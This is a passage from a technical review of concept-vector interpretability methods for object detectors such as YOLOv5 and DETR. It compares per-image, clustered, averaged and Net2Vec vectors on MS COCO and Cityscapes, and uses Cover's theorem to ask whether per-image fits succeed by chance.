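A smooth change across the per-image vectors could matter as much to someone checking a detector as a gap between groups, because a single vector from the middle of the range would still fit the nearest and most distant cars badly. But if the change were smooth, it would make no sense to ask how many kinds of car the network has learned.

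The fit may also contribute to the grouping by distance, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the network. Enlarging a coarse map blends a distant car's activations with those of the road around it, so the car's vector may need different weights even if the network represents all cars alike. The length of the vectors could vary with the size of the car for the same reason.

### Whether random subsets would find the same groups

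Mikriukov and colleagues argue that fitting Net2Vec to random subsets of the photographs could not have found these groups, because the subsets would average the sub-concepts away. They support this with the calculation from the previous section, not with an experiment. If 10 of 100 photographs show distant cars, a random subset of 10 almost never includes at least seven of them. This result depends heavily on the assumed share of photographs that show distant cars.

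The chance that a random subset includes at least seven photographs of distant cars rises to about 1.4% if 33 of the 100 photographs show distant cars, and to about 16% if half do. With three sub-concepts of equal size, a thousand random subsets would include about 14 with at least seven photographs of distant cars, and about 14 for each of the other two sub-concepts. Fitting a vector to every subset would take a hundred times as much computation as fitting one to each photograph, but it would be possible. Smaller subsets also raise the chance. When only 10 of the 100 photographs show distant cars, a random pair has a 0.9% chance of containing two of them.

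In another respect, the calculation favors random subsets too much. Net2Vec's loss counts pixels, so three near cars in a subset can easily outweigh seven distant ones, and the fit will then probably still produce a vector for near cars.

Random subsets are a poor way to find rare sub-concepts, especially those with small objects, but they might reveal common ones. Sorting the photographs first works better if one already knows what to sort by. Schwalbe, for example, sorted them by people's height in the image. Per-image vectors let one look for groups without knowing in advance what distinguishes them.

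### Encoders trained on street scenes

Paulke and colleagues looked for such groups in 2026 and didn't find any. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities, and compared three ways of training a network without labels. Barlow Twins trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. A denoising autoencoder learns to remove added noise. Relative patch location cuts the image into a 3 by 3 grid and trains the network to predict which cell a patch came from.

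Each network was the encoder half of a U-Net, a convolutional network for labelling every pixel. Paulke and colleagues shrank the photographs from 1024 by 2048 pixels to 128 by 256, then fitted per-image vectors in the deepest layer for the concepts road, building, vegetation, car and person. They also included an untrained encoder with random weights.

| | Untrained | Patch location | Barlow Twins | Denoising |
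|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance within "car" | 1.67 | 5.42 | 5.57 | 4.83 |
| Distance within a concept, average of five | 1.98 | 5.20 | 6.04 | 4.58 |
| Distance between concepts | 4.99 | 14.99 | 17.80 | 24.51 |
| Between divided by within | 2.52 | 2.88 | 2.95 | 5.35 |
| Silhouette score | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Error rate of the clusters | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

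The silhouette score is high when vectors are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the five concepts, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The denoising encoder separates the five concepts perfectly, but no encoder's vectors form distinct groups within a concept. Paulke and colleagues take this to mean that the vectors reflect a coherent but non-hierarchical organisation of concepts.

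This contradicts the result for YOLOv5 and DETR less directly than it may seem. A car 80 pixels wide in the original photograph is only 10 pixels wide after shrinking, and the deepest layer's grid is much coarser still, so many distant cars probably vanished from the labels. Street photographs also tend to show cars at several distances. Because one label covers them all, nearly every vector for "car" would mix near and distant cars, leaving no separate groups to find. Unlike YOLOv5 and DETR, none of the networks tested here had learned to detect objects.

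The difference may also come from the teams' grouping methods. Cutting a Ward tree by hand guarantees at least two groups, while the maps and Gaussian mixtures that Paulke and colleagues used can show just one. Running both procedures on the same vectors would show whether this explains the difference. Until someone does that, the finding is a reason for caution, particularly for carmakers, because the method revealed no sub-concepts in street scenes, where they most need to find weaknesses with distant cars.

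The untrained encoder's ratio of 2.52 is not far below the 2.95 and 2.88 of two trained encoders. Its clusters get 49% of the vectors right, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common concepts. Random filters still pass on colour and brightness, which help to tell vegetation from road. Some grouping by concept therefore does not prove that a network has learned the concept. An untrained YOLOv5 or DETR would be a valuable control for the results on detectors.

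Paulke and colleagues also report that the frozen encoders with better separation give better results when used to label every pixel of a street scene. The mean IoU was 0.457 for the denoising encoder, 0.421 for Barlow Twins and 0.349 for patch location, the same order as in the table. They call the correlation strong, but three encoders would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

### Cars, trucks and buses

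When Mikriukov and colleagues cluster many concepts together, animals and vehicles end up in different parts of the clustering tree. Capybaras, which none of the networks was trained to recognize, join the other animals, and the networks sometimes confuse them with bears, most of which are brown in MS COCO. Among the vehicles, cars, trucks and buses overlap. In 2023, clustering these three concepts alone in YOLOv5 gave 18 groups with a purity of only 0.77, even with three joined layers.

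In the 2025 version, Mikriukov and colleagues find the same overlap in DETR's second encoder layer and in two classifiers, and trace it to the data. Some regions of photographs are wrongly labeled with two categories. The "truck" category is also very broad and includes pickups, vans and semi-trailers. Pickups, for instance, end up in groups of cars. They recommend correcting the labels and splitting "truck" into narrower categories.

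Car and truck vectors may overlap even if the layer can distinguish cars from trucks, because a per-image vector only has to separate the car from the rest of its image. If the image contains no truck, the fit doesn't penalize a vector that also responds to trucks, and features that all vehicles share may be enough to separate the car from its surroundings. Testing whether the layer can distinguish the two would require fitting a vector directly to car pixels against truck pixels.

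### Purity and retrieval

The 2025 version measures how mixed the vectors are in three ways. The first is the purity of the groups. The second is retrieval, which ranks all the other vectors by their distance from a given one. Suppose the five nearest vectors to a car's are car, truck, car, car and bus. Counting down the ranking to each car in turn, the share of cars is 1 of 1, 2 of 3 and 3 of 4. The usual form of average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.81. Averaging over all 3,212 vectors gives the mean average precision (mAP).

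| Layer | Purity | mAP, 5 nearest | mAP, 40 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, block 6 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| YOLOv5, block 14 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| YOLOv5, block 20 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| DETR, backbone stage 3 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| DETR, encoder layer 2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DETR, encoder layer 6 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

These purities are far below the 0.9 of 2023, but the two can't be compared directly, because purity depends on how many concepts there are and how similar they are. On PASCAL VOC, DETR's second encoder layer reaches 0.68. The number of groups on MS COCO also seems too low for a 5% size limit. An overall purity of 0.22 means that few groups can have passed the 80% limit, so splitting should have continued until nearly every group was below 5%. That would normally take more than 20 groups, but DETR's last encoder layer has 17.3 on average. Perhaps the 2025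 runs used a higher size limit, which would also lower the purity.

Retrieval avoids this problem because it needs no groups. It works best for people, with an mAP of 0.92 for the five nearest vectors in DETR's second encoder layer, compared with 0.71 for animals and 0.68 for vehicles. But people are also by far the easiest to retrieve by chance, because they account for 500 of the 3,212 vectors, while the average animal category has 109.

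In most of the classifiers, the last tested layer has the highest scores, but in both detectors a middle layer does. DETR's scores fall in the last encoder layer even though per-image vectors there still reconstruct labels well, with an average IoU of 0.64. These vectors separate cars from their surroundings in each photograph, but either they have little in common across photographs, or they are not much more alike than vectors for different concepts are. The first explanation seems likelier, since averaged vectors also do badly in that layer.

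Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that shortcuts let the detector bypass the last encoder layers, which would leave the second layer to do most of the general processing. They assume each encoder layer connects to the decoder layer at the same level. In DETR's standard design, however, every decoder layer uses the output of the last encoder layer, so the detector can't bypass it. The last layer may instead distinguish individual objects more than categories. This would fit the attention patterns Carion and colleagues observed there, but nobody has tested it with per-image vectors.

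### Separation

The third measure, the separation score, is based on the closest pair of vectors from different concepts. In DETR's second encoder layer, trucks and buses both score 0.11 against all other concepts, cars 0.14, dogs 0.21 and cats 0.22. Zebras have the highest score, 0.73, followed by giraffes with 0.66. Cars, trucks and buses are close together in all six networks, as are buses and trains, and cats and dogs.

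The score depends on the closest pair of vectors, so a single labeling error can distort it. Suppose an annotator has outlined the same pickup twice in one photograph, once as "car" and once as "truck". Both labels produce the same vector, because the fit always starts from zeros and uses the same activations. The distance between the two concepts is then 0, even if every other car vector is far from every other truck vector. Mikriukov and colleagues found this kind of label error in MS COCO, so some of the low scores may come from a few photographs.

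The scores for elephants suggest the same conclusion. Elephants score 0.56 in DETR but only 0.10 in YOLOv5, while retrieval scores for animals in the same two layers differ much less (0.71 against 0.60 for the five nearest vectors). A few elephants with unusual vectors could produce such a gap.

An alternative measure in the appendix of the 2025 version counts how many trucks are closer to a car than to any other truck. It is less sensitive to single images, since one mislabelled pickup changes the count by only about one. The measure isn't symmetric, and its value for cars among trucks is higher than for cars among any other concept. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that "car" has more images than any concept except "person", and this alone makes it more likely that some car lies close to a given truck. Drawing the same number of images for each concept would remove that advantage.

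### Outliers

To find unusual images of a concept, the 2025 version adds up the distances from each vector to all the others of the same concept. The images with the largest sums are the outliers. They include a capybara whose label covers only its outline, a person with only a hand in view, blurred cats, and scenes with similar animals together, such as a cat and a dog on a sofa. The capybara label is an error in the data, and the other images may be hard cases for the network.

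The sum of distances doesn't distinguish an isolated image from a member of a small group. Suppose 90 cars have nearly the same vector and 10 distant cars share another, at a distance of 1 from the first. Each distant car has a sum of 90 and each other car a sum of 10, so all ten distant cars count as outliers, although they form a tight sub-concept. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using the Gaussian mixtures instead and looking for vectors that fit none of the clouds well. A tight group with its own cloud would not count as unusual, but their other suggestion, looking for clouds with little weight, would flag it.

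The 2023 version repeated the clustering over 50 random draws and labeled an image "hard" if, more than half the time, it landed in a group that failed the limits on purity or size. Most of the images that were hard for both YOLOv5 and SSD showed small or partly hidden objects. Mikriukov and colleagues note that the layers they used don't encode small objects, so some of these images may be hard only in those layers. They recommend the stricter limits for finding hard images, because the looser ones allow more mixing and miss some outliers.

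### Naming a new mask

The 2023 version also tested whether the groups carry over to new images. It used six categories (cars, motorcycles, aeroplanes, cats, horses and elephants) and held out a fifth of the vectors. It predicted the category of each held-out vector by a vote among the 5, 7 or 9 nearest training vectors and, separately, by the most common category in the group with the nearest cluster vector.

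For block 10 of YOLOv5, the F1 score averaged about 0.85 with neighbours and 0.89 with cluster vectors. With three joined layers, the scores were about 0.86 and 0.91. SSD scored lower, at about 0.74 with neighbours and 0.82 to 0.84 with cluster vectors. Cluster vectors may do better because averaging removes some details specific to single photographs. The six categories are easy to tell apart, though, since they leave out trucks and buses and include cats but not dogs.

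The test also doesn't measure how well the vectors find objects in a new photograph. Someone has to outline the object before the method can predict its name, because the method fits the new vector to that outline. A simpler method could also use the outline, for example by averaging the activations inside it and comparing the result with averages from known cars and cats. Unless the fitted vectors outperform such a method, the F1 scores mainly confirm that the layer's activations differ between these six categories. Finding the object without an outline requires applying a cluster vector or an averaged vector directly to the new activation map.

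## How much accuracy a single global vector loses

The main comparison between global and per-image vectors comes from the 2025 version of the study by Mikriukov and colleagues. They scored every kind of vector on the same 3,212 concept labels from MS COCO, with the same sigmoid threshold of 0.5. The labels cover 19 concepts, so each layer has 19 Net2Vec vectors and 3,212 per-image vectors. The table gives the average IoU for the two detectors.

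| | YOLOv5, block 6 | YOLOv5, block 14 | YOLOv5, block 20 | DETR, backbone stage 3 | DETR, encoder layer 2 | DETR, encoder layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image vectors | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Cluster vectors | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Net2Vec | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Averaged vectors | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
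| Net2Vec, 16 channels | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Best single channel | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Net2Vec scores 0.05 to 0.30 lower than the per-image vectors in all six layers. With this many labels, chance could hardly shift an average by more than 0.01, so even the 0.05 gap is probably real.

The best single channels reach an IoU of only about 0.2. Sixteen channels do better, but most of Net2Vec's accuracy in DETR depends on the other 240. In the last encoder layer, keeping only the 16 largest weights, without refitting, gives an IoU of 0.28, compared with 0.59 for all 256.

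### The gap in deeper layers

In DETR, the gap between Net2Vec and the per-image vectors shrinks from 0.30 in the backbone to 0.12 in the second encoder layer and 0.05 in the sixth. In YOLOv5, it shrinks from 0.26 to 0.13 and then stays there. This fits the expectation that early layers have not yet merged the different appearances of an object.

The gap shrinks both because the global vector improves and because the per-image reconstructions get worse. Between DETR's backbone and its last encoder layer, Net2Vec gains 0.14 and the per-image vectors lose 0.11, so nearly half of the narrowing comes from the per-image decline. In YOLOv5, Net2Vec gains 0.07 and the per-image vectors lose 0.06.

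The number of channels could also affect the gap, since it falls from 1,024 in DETR's backbone stage to 256 in its encoder layers, but it can't be the whole explanation. The gap halves between blocks 6 and 20 of YOLOv5 and more than halves between DETR's second and sixth encoder layers, even though the number of channels and the grid are the same within each pair.

Per-image scores are a poor guide to choosing a layer for a global vector. In DETR, the ranking of the three layers reverses between per-image vectors and Net2Vec's global vectors. The backbone stage is the best layer for per-image vectors and the worst for Net2Vec.

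Example masks can also fail to show the gap. Mikriukov and colleagues show masks from the last layer of the classifier EfficientNet and find little visible difference between the per-image, cluster and Net2Vec versions, because the three perform almost equally in that layer, averaging 0.54, 0.54 and 0.53.

### People, vehicles and animals

The next table splits the comparison by type of concept. Each cell gives the IoU for Net2Vec first and for the per-image vectors second.

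| | YOLOv5, block 6 | YOLOv5, block 14 | YOLOv5, block 20 | DETR, backbone stage 3 | DETR, encoder layer 2 | DETR, encoder layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (500 labels) | 0.51, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.64 | 0.54, 0.64 | 0.52, 0.76 | 0.63, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| Vehicles (1,622) | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.37, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.64 | 0.52, 0.59 |
| Animals (1,090) | 0.52, 0.74 | 0.57, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.55, 0.81 | 0.65, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.71 |

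Vehicles have the largest gap in every layer, up to 0.35 in DETR's backbone. They also make up half the labels, so they raise the overall gap. In DETR's last encoder layer, a single vector for people loses only 0.02.

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that performance varies because some concepts are more heterogeneous than others. That is plausible for vehicles, since MS COCO labels many kinds of vehicle as "truck". Performance may also vary because Net2Vec's loss gives more weight to close vehicles, whereas the average IoU counts every photograph equally. A global vector could then do badly on distant cars even if the layer represents all cars alike. Splitting the scores by object size within each concept would help to distinguish the two explanations.

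### Fitting one vector or averaging many

Net2Vec and the averaged vector both represent a concept with one vector of the same length, but the averaged vector scores lower in every layer. The gap is between 0.11 and 0.28 in the detectors, and the four classifiers show the same pattern in all 11 layers tested. Mikriukov and colleagues explain that averaging keeps only the strongest shared directions and erases finer details. They note that the averaged vector's scores are similar to those of Net2Vec with 16 channels.

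Averaging can fail even where a single vector would work. In an invented example, channel 1 responds to cars, channel 2 to red surfaces and channel 3 to white ones. One photograph shows a white car, with activation $(1, 0, 1)$ at each pixel, in front of a red wall, with $(0, 1, 0)$. Another shows a red car, with $(1, 1, 0)$, in front of a white wall, with $(0, 0, 1)$. Fitting each photograph separately gives vectors close to $(1, -1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$. These point in very different directions, with a cosine of $-1/3$, and applying either one to the other photograph gives exactly the wrong result. Yet the vector $(3, -1, -1)$ reconstructs both photographs perfectly, with a weighted sum of 2 on each car and $-1$ on each wall.

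If both kinds of photograph are equally common, the averaged vector is $(1, 0, 0)$, which also works. But if three quarters of the photographs show red cars in front of white walls, the average is $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$. This gives both the white car and the red wall in the other kind of photograph a sum of 0.5, so it marks that whole photograph as car. The vector $(3, -1, -1)$ still works on every photograph.

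Something similar may happen in DETR's last encoder layer. In the retrieval test, this layer's per-image vectors had little in common across photographs, and the averaged vectors score only 0.31. But Net2Vec gets its best score in this layer, 0.59, which is 92% of the per-image score. Very different per-image vectors are therefore weak evidence that a concept needs several vectors. Many vectors can give nearly the same mask for one photograph, and fitting may produce one that doesn't work on other photographs.

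This affects another proposal by Mikriukov and colleagues, which is to compare Net2Vec with the averaged vector to see how well a network generalises a concept. The two should score alike if the concept occupies one compact region. DETR's last encoder layer is the worst of the six by this measure, with a difference of 0.28. The comparison may show how widely the per-image vectors scatter, but it doesn't show how well one vector can represent the concept.

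### Testing on the same photographs

Each per-image vector is scored on the photograph it was fitted to. The other vectors are apparently also scored on photographs they were fitted to, since the comparison uses all 3,212 MS COCO labels in the study. But this helps the per-image vectors far more. In block 6 of YOLOv5, they have 822,272 weights in total to fit the 3,212 labels, while the 19 Net2Vec vectors have 4,864. A per-image vector can match some of its label by chance, while a vector shared by hundreds of photographs can't adapt much to the details of any one of them.

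Researchers usually score global vectors on new photographs, as Fong and Vedaldi did, and as Motzkus and colleagues did when they applied Net2Vec to detectors. Schwalbe and colleagues also use separate test images, but they reasonably leave out per-image vectors, which are not meant to generalise. They therefore do not measure the accuracy gap between global and per-image vectors. Paulke and colleagues used per-image vectors in 2026, but they measured how the vectors cluster, not how well they reconstruct labels.

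A fairer test would be to fit a vector to one video frame and score it on a frame from a second later, where the car and the street are nearly the same but the details of the activations have changed. If the vector kept most of its accuracy, its advantage over Net2Vec would come from the scene and not from details specific to one image.

### Why the per-image score is not a ceiling

Mikriukov and colleagues' results for classifiers contradict their description of the per-image average as the highest score that cluster vectors and averaged vectors could reach. In EfficientNet's last layer, the per-image vectors average 0.58 on animals, while the cluster vectors reach 0.63 and Net2Vec reaches 0.64. Net2Vec also scores higher than the per-image vectors in Swin's last layer, on both people (0.57 against 0.54) and animals (0.66 against 0.62), and in ViT's last layer on animals (0.62 against 0.60).

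The per-image fits that scored a lower IoU than Net2Vec on the same image must have missed better vectors, because each of them could have chosen the Net2Vec vector.

Some of these losses come from fits that failed and scored 0. In the test of starting weights, 6.7% of the fits failed in Swin's last layer and 10.2% in ViT's. If the failures are spread evenly over the concepts, leaving them out raises the per-image averages enough to match or beat Net2Vec. In EfficientNet's last layer, only 2.7% failed, or about 26 of the 950 images. Even if all 26 were among the 500 animal images, the remaining animal fits would average 0.61, below Net2Vec's 0.64.

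A second cause is that the loss and the IoU can prefer different masks. Take a car that fills 5% of a photograph, and compare two masks:

| | Whole car and an equal area of road | Nine tenths of the car and no road |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Agreement, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.0925 | 0.0903 |
| Agreement, $\alpha = 0.80$ | 0.2200 | 0.2260 |

If the per-image fit sets $\alpha$ from the photograph's own share of car pixels, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and the mask with the much worse IoU gets the lower loss. Net2Vec sets $\alpha$ from the average share across the dataset. If cars fill 20% of the average photograph, $\alpha$ is 0.80 and the better mask gets the lower loss. Vectors fitted with a per-image $\alpha$ would therefore tend to give oversized masks for small objects. This should matter most on coarse grids, where a mask often has to either miss the edge of an object or include some background.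 The last layers of EfficientNet and Swin, for example, have only 7 by 7 positions at the usual input size.

A better ceiling would be easy to compute. One could start each per-image fit from the Net2Vec vector and keep whichever vector scores higher, before or after fitting. The per-image average could then never fall below Net2Vec's. Mikriukov and colleagues already suggest this starting point for future work, though mainly to make the fit faster. They also suggest adding a penalty to the loss,

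$$\gamma \, \lVert v - v_{\text{global}} \rVert^2,$$

which keeps the per-image vector $v$ close to the global one. With $\gamma = 0$ the vector is free, and with a very large $\gamma$ it is almost the global vector. Plotting the IoU against $\gamma$ would show how far the vectors have to move from the global one to gain their extra accuracy. If a small move were enough, the global vector would be a good summary of the concept despite its lower score.

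Net2Vec doesn't beat the per-image vectors in any of the detector layers, but the same flaws in the fit may affect the size of the gap. A better fit would widen the gap, while testing on new images would probably narrow it. The 0.05 gap in DETR's last encoder layer could therefore change considerably in either direction.

### How the cluster vectors were matched

Cluster vectors beat Net2Vec in five of the six detector layers, by 0.05 to 0.08, and lose by 0.05 in DETR's last. Mikriukov and colleagues say that they used the "best matching" cluster vectors but do not explain how they chose them. There are at least three possibilities:

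- For each photograph, they chose the cluster vector whose mask had the highest IoU with the label.
- They used the vector of the cluster that contains the photograph's own per-image vector.
- They chose one cluster vector per concept, the one that did best across all its photographs.

The first two require the photograph's own label, directly or through the per-image vector, so neither would work on a new photograph. The third uses labels only to choose a vector for the concept, and that vector could then be applied to any photograph. Mikriukov and colleagues write that cluster vectors should work well on samples from the same cluster, which suggests the second possibility but doesn't confirm it.

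Choosing the better vector for each photograph can raise the score even if the clusters are meaningless. Suppose each of two vectors scores 0.6 on a random half of the photographs and 0.4 on the others. Each averages 0.50, but the better of the two averages 0.55, because both score 0.4 on only a quarter of the photographs. This gain of 0.05 is about as large as the lead over Net2Vec in some detector layers.

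Net2Vec could be given the same advantage by fitting a separate Net2Vec vector to the photographs in each cluster and matching these vectors to photographs in the same way. They seem likely to beat the cluster vectors, given how much accuracy averaging loses elsewhere. If they do, it would be better to use the per-image vectors only to sort the photographs into clusters, and then fit a new vector to each cluster.

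The loss in DETR's last layer is more informative because it occurs despite any help from the matching. The clusters there are mixed, with a purity of only 0.22, but purity doesn't explain the results in other networks. Swin's last layer has the purest clusters, at 0.61, yet its cluster vectors trail Net2Vec by 0.10. In the first tested layer of MobileNetV3, purity is only 0.26, but the cluster vectors lead by 0.08.

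In all six networks, the cluster vectors do worst relative to Net2Vec in the last tested layer. They fall behind it in four layers, all in transformers: DETR's last, Swin's last, and two in ViT. Mikriukov and colleagues' description of the cluster vectors as consistently comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better therefore overstates the results. In most of these layers, a single fitted vector comes close to the per-image scores, so using several vectors can add little, while averaging still loses some accuracy.

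### The opposite result in 2023

In the 2023 version, Mikriukov and colleagues compared averaged vectors with Net2Vec on seven categories in block 10 of YOLOv5, and the averaged vectors did better overall. With the best threshold for each category, the averaged vector had the higher IoU in six categories and was 0.01 lower in the seventh. Its mean IoU was 0.58, against 0.50 for Net2Vec, and its largest lead was 0.20. It also had a larger area under the curve of IoU against threshold in all seven.

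In 2025, Schwalbe and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the per-image study, again found that averaged vectors scored slightly higher than Net2Vec. They tested seven networks, including YOLOv5 and DETR. The averaged vectors scored 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48 in early, middle and late layers, compared with 0.23, 0.38 and 0.45 for Net2Vec. Training Net2Vec for longer did not change this ranking.

| | GCPV, 2023 | LoCE, 2025 | Background study, 2025 |
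|---|---|---|---|
| Better global vector | averaged, usually | Net2Vec | averaged, slightly |
| Loss for per-image vectors | absolute error with penalties | Net2Vec's | weighted cross-entropy |
| Photographs | MS COCO, no very small objects | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC and ImageNetS50 |
| Scored on separate test images | not specified | apparently not | yes |

The choice of cut can reverse a ranking like this. On the first toy photograph, the averaged vector $(0.75, 0.25)$ marks all nine positions when the sigmoid is cut at one half, for an IoU of 4/9. Net2Vec's winning vector, $(4, -1)$, gets 4/6. The averaged vector's sums are at least 1.5 on the car and at most 1 on the background, except at one background position that no vector can distinguish from the car. A cut between 1 and 1.5 therefore raises its IoU to 4/5, while the best cut for $(4, -1)$ gives 3/4. On the second photograph, neither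 vector gets more than 1/9 at any cut. The averaged vector therefore ranks below Net2Vec's under the 2025 rule but above it under the 2023 rule.

In real layers, the averaged vector may also rank positions well but put the boundary in the wrong place. The 2023 results can't confirm this because they don't include the IoU at a threshold of one half. The larger areas can't confirm it either, because they also depend on the vector's length.

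The categories are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The 2023 comparison included only vehicles and animals, but Net2Vec beats the averaged vectors for both in every detector layer of the 2025 comparison. The choice of layer can't be the main reason the two 2025 studies disagree, because both use the same last layer in DETR, ViT, Swin and EfficientNet. Across these four layers, Mikriukov and colleagues' averaged vectors have a mean of 0.31 and their Net2Vec vectors about 0.55. Schwalbe and colleagues' corresponding averages, 0.48 and 0.45, also include three other networks, but these are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

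Small objects are a better candidate. The 2023 version left out the smallest ones, and objects in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet photographs tend to be larger than those in MS COCO. A plain average gives the vector for a tiny, distant car the same weight as the vector for a close one, although the distant car's vector is much less reliable because it comes from only a few pixels. The distant car has little influence on Net2Vec's loss, so including many tiny objects should harm the averaged vector more than Net2Vec's.

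The loss function may also affect how much averaging reduces accuracy. The 2023 fit started every weight at 1 and penalised large weights. For the 256 channels of block 10, the penalty starts at $(256 + 16)/256$, or about 1.06, while the mask error is at most 1. The penalty therefore pushes strongly towards smaller weights on every photograph, which may keep the vectors more alike and make averaging less harmful. Cross-entropy, which Schwalbe and colleagues used for both methods, avoids the local minima of Net2Vec's loss and may also give more consistent vectors.

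Mikriukov and colleagues could test the first two explanations without fitting new per-image vectors, by rescoring the 2025 vectors with the best cut and then averaging and scoring them again without the smallest objects. Testing the effect of the loss would require new fits. Until someone separates these effects, the poor scores of averaged vectors in 2025 are better read as a result of that setup than as a general fact about averaging.

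## What per-image vectors pick up besides the concept

A per-image vector can reconstruct a car's label well without showing much about how the network represents cars. With hundreds of weights for a single mask, it may fit the label partly by chance. It also only has to separate the car from one street, so its weights may reflect the street as much as the car. Either effect would raise the per-image scores and widen the gap to Net2Vec. That gap ranges from 0.05 to 0.30 in the detectors.

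### How many masks a weighted sum can fit

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat boundary through the origin can split a set of points in two. A concept vector without an offset defines such a boundary. The count holds for points in general position, meaning that in a space with C dimensions, any C or fewer of the points are linearly independent.

With two channels, the boundary is a line. As it turns through a full circle, it crosses each of $p$ points twice, and each crossing moves one point to the other side. This gives $2p$ labellings, or 8 of the 16 possible for four points. For the nine positions of the first toy photograph, the limit is 18 of 512 masks. Several of those positions lie in the same direction from the origin, so they aren't in general position, and the actual number is 10.

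For more channels, Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that produces some labelling of the old points can also pass through the new point, that labelling gives two new ones, because a slight tilt puts the new point on either side. Every other labelling gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that split in two is the total for a space with one dimension fewer. Writing $L(p, C)$ for the number of labellings of $p$ points with C channels,

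$$L(p+1, C) = L(p, C) + L(p, C-1), \qquad L(p, C) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{C-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

Dividing by $2^p$ gives the share of all possible labellings, which equals the chance that $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $C$ heads. If $p$ is at most $C$, the share is 1, so every mask has a vector that reproduces it exactly. At $p = 2C$ the share is one half, and with hundreds of channels it falls sharply around that point. A vector with 256 weights can separate practically every labelling of 400 points, but practically none of 850.

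The table applies this to some detector layers for a 640 by 640 image. Rescaling the maps to 100 by 100 adds no degrees of freedom, because the extra positions are interpolated from neighbouring ones.

| Layer | Positions | Channels | Masks on the grid that a vector can fit | Average IoU, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, block 8 | 400 | 512 | all | 0.67 |
| YOLOv5, block 9 | 400 | 512 | all | 0.54 |
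| YOLOv5, block 23 | 400 | 512 | all | 0.57 |
| DETR, backbone stage 3 | 1,600 | 1,024 | practically all | 0.75 |
| DETR, condensing layer | 400 | 256 | practically all | 0.64 |
| YOLOv5, block 6 | 1,600 | 256 | practically none | 0.69 |
| YOLOv5, block 16 | 6,400 | 256 | practically none | 0.67 |

Spare weights are clearly not enough for a high score. If chance fits produced the high scores, blocks 9 and 23 should do best because they can fit any mask, but they have the lowest scores in the table, while block 16 reaches 0.67. The comparison isn't clean, since coarse grids and failed fits also lower the scores of blocks 9 and 23. Neighbouring activation pixels are often so alike that separating them in an arbitrary pattern would take very large weights, which a fit of 50 small steps can't reach.

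### The drop in DETR's condensing layer

Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.75 to 0.64 in DETR's condensing layer to lost information. Cover's result suggests another explanation, which is that fewer weights leave less room for chance fits. DETR's usual preprocessing enlarges a 640 by 480 photograph until the backbone's output has 25 by 34, or 850, positions. On that grid, weights on the backbone's 2,048 channels could fit every possible mask, while weights on the condensing layer's 256 channels could fit practically none.

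The explanation fails because the 0.75 belongs to the backbone's third stage, which has 1,024 channels. Between that stage and the condensing layer, channels and positions both shrink by a factor of about four, so the ratio of positions to channels stays nearly the same. The score also rises again in the first encoder layer, where a vector has no more weights than in the condensing layer. This is an inference from the layer sizes, and the paper gives no grid size for DETR, but the ratio is the same at any input size. Scoring per-image vectors on the 2,048-channel output itself would be a better test.

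### Compact masks are easier

Cover's result counts all masks equally, but most concept labels are compact blobs, which can be much easier to fit than a typical mask. If a layer's channels carry enough information about position that weighted sums of them can produce a constant, $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$, then six coefficients on these terms are enough to mark the inside of any ellipse, whatever it contains.

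Detectors get information about position from several sources. DETR adds a code for each position to the inputs of its encoder's attention, and convolutional layers can infer some position information from the padding at the image's edges. A per-image vector could therefore partly encode where the car is, which a global vector can't rely on because the cars in other photographs are elsewhere. So even in block 16, where Cover's count almost rules out chance fits, some of the 0.67 could come from the car's location.

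### Controls for chance fits

Mikriukov and colleagues rely on the weighted sum's simplicity to prevent overfitting, so they see no need to stop the fit early. Schwalbe and colleagues make a similar argument. Their vectors usually have at most 500 weights, and each image supplies at least 256 positions, so ten training images give at least five times as many positions as weights. This argument holds for a global vector, but a per-image vector is fitted to only one image and may have more weights than positions. They write of the "local overfitting" of per-image vectors but consider it an advantage because it captures how much a concept varies.

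Language model researchers have a standard way to measure this problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict those tags instead. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag.

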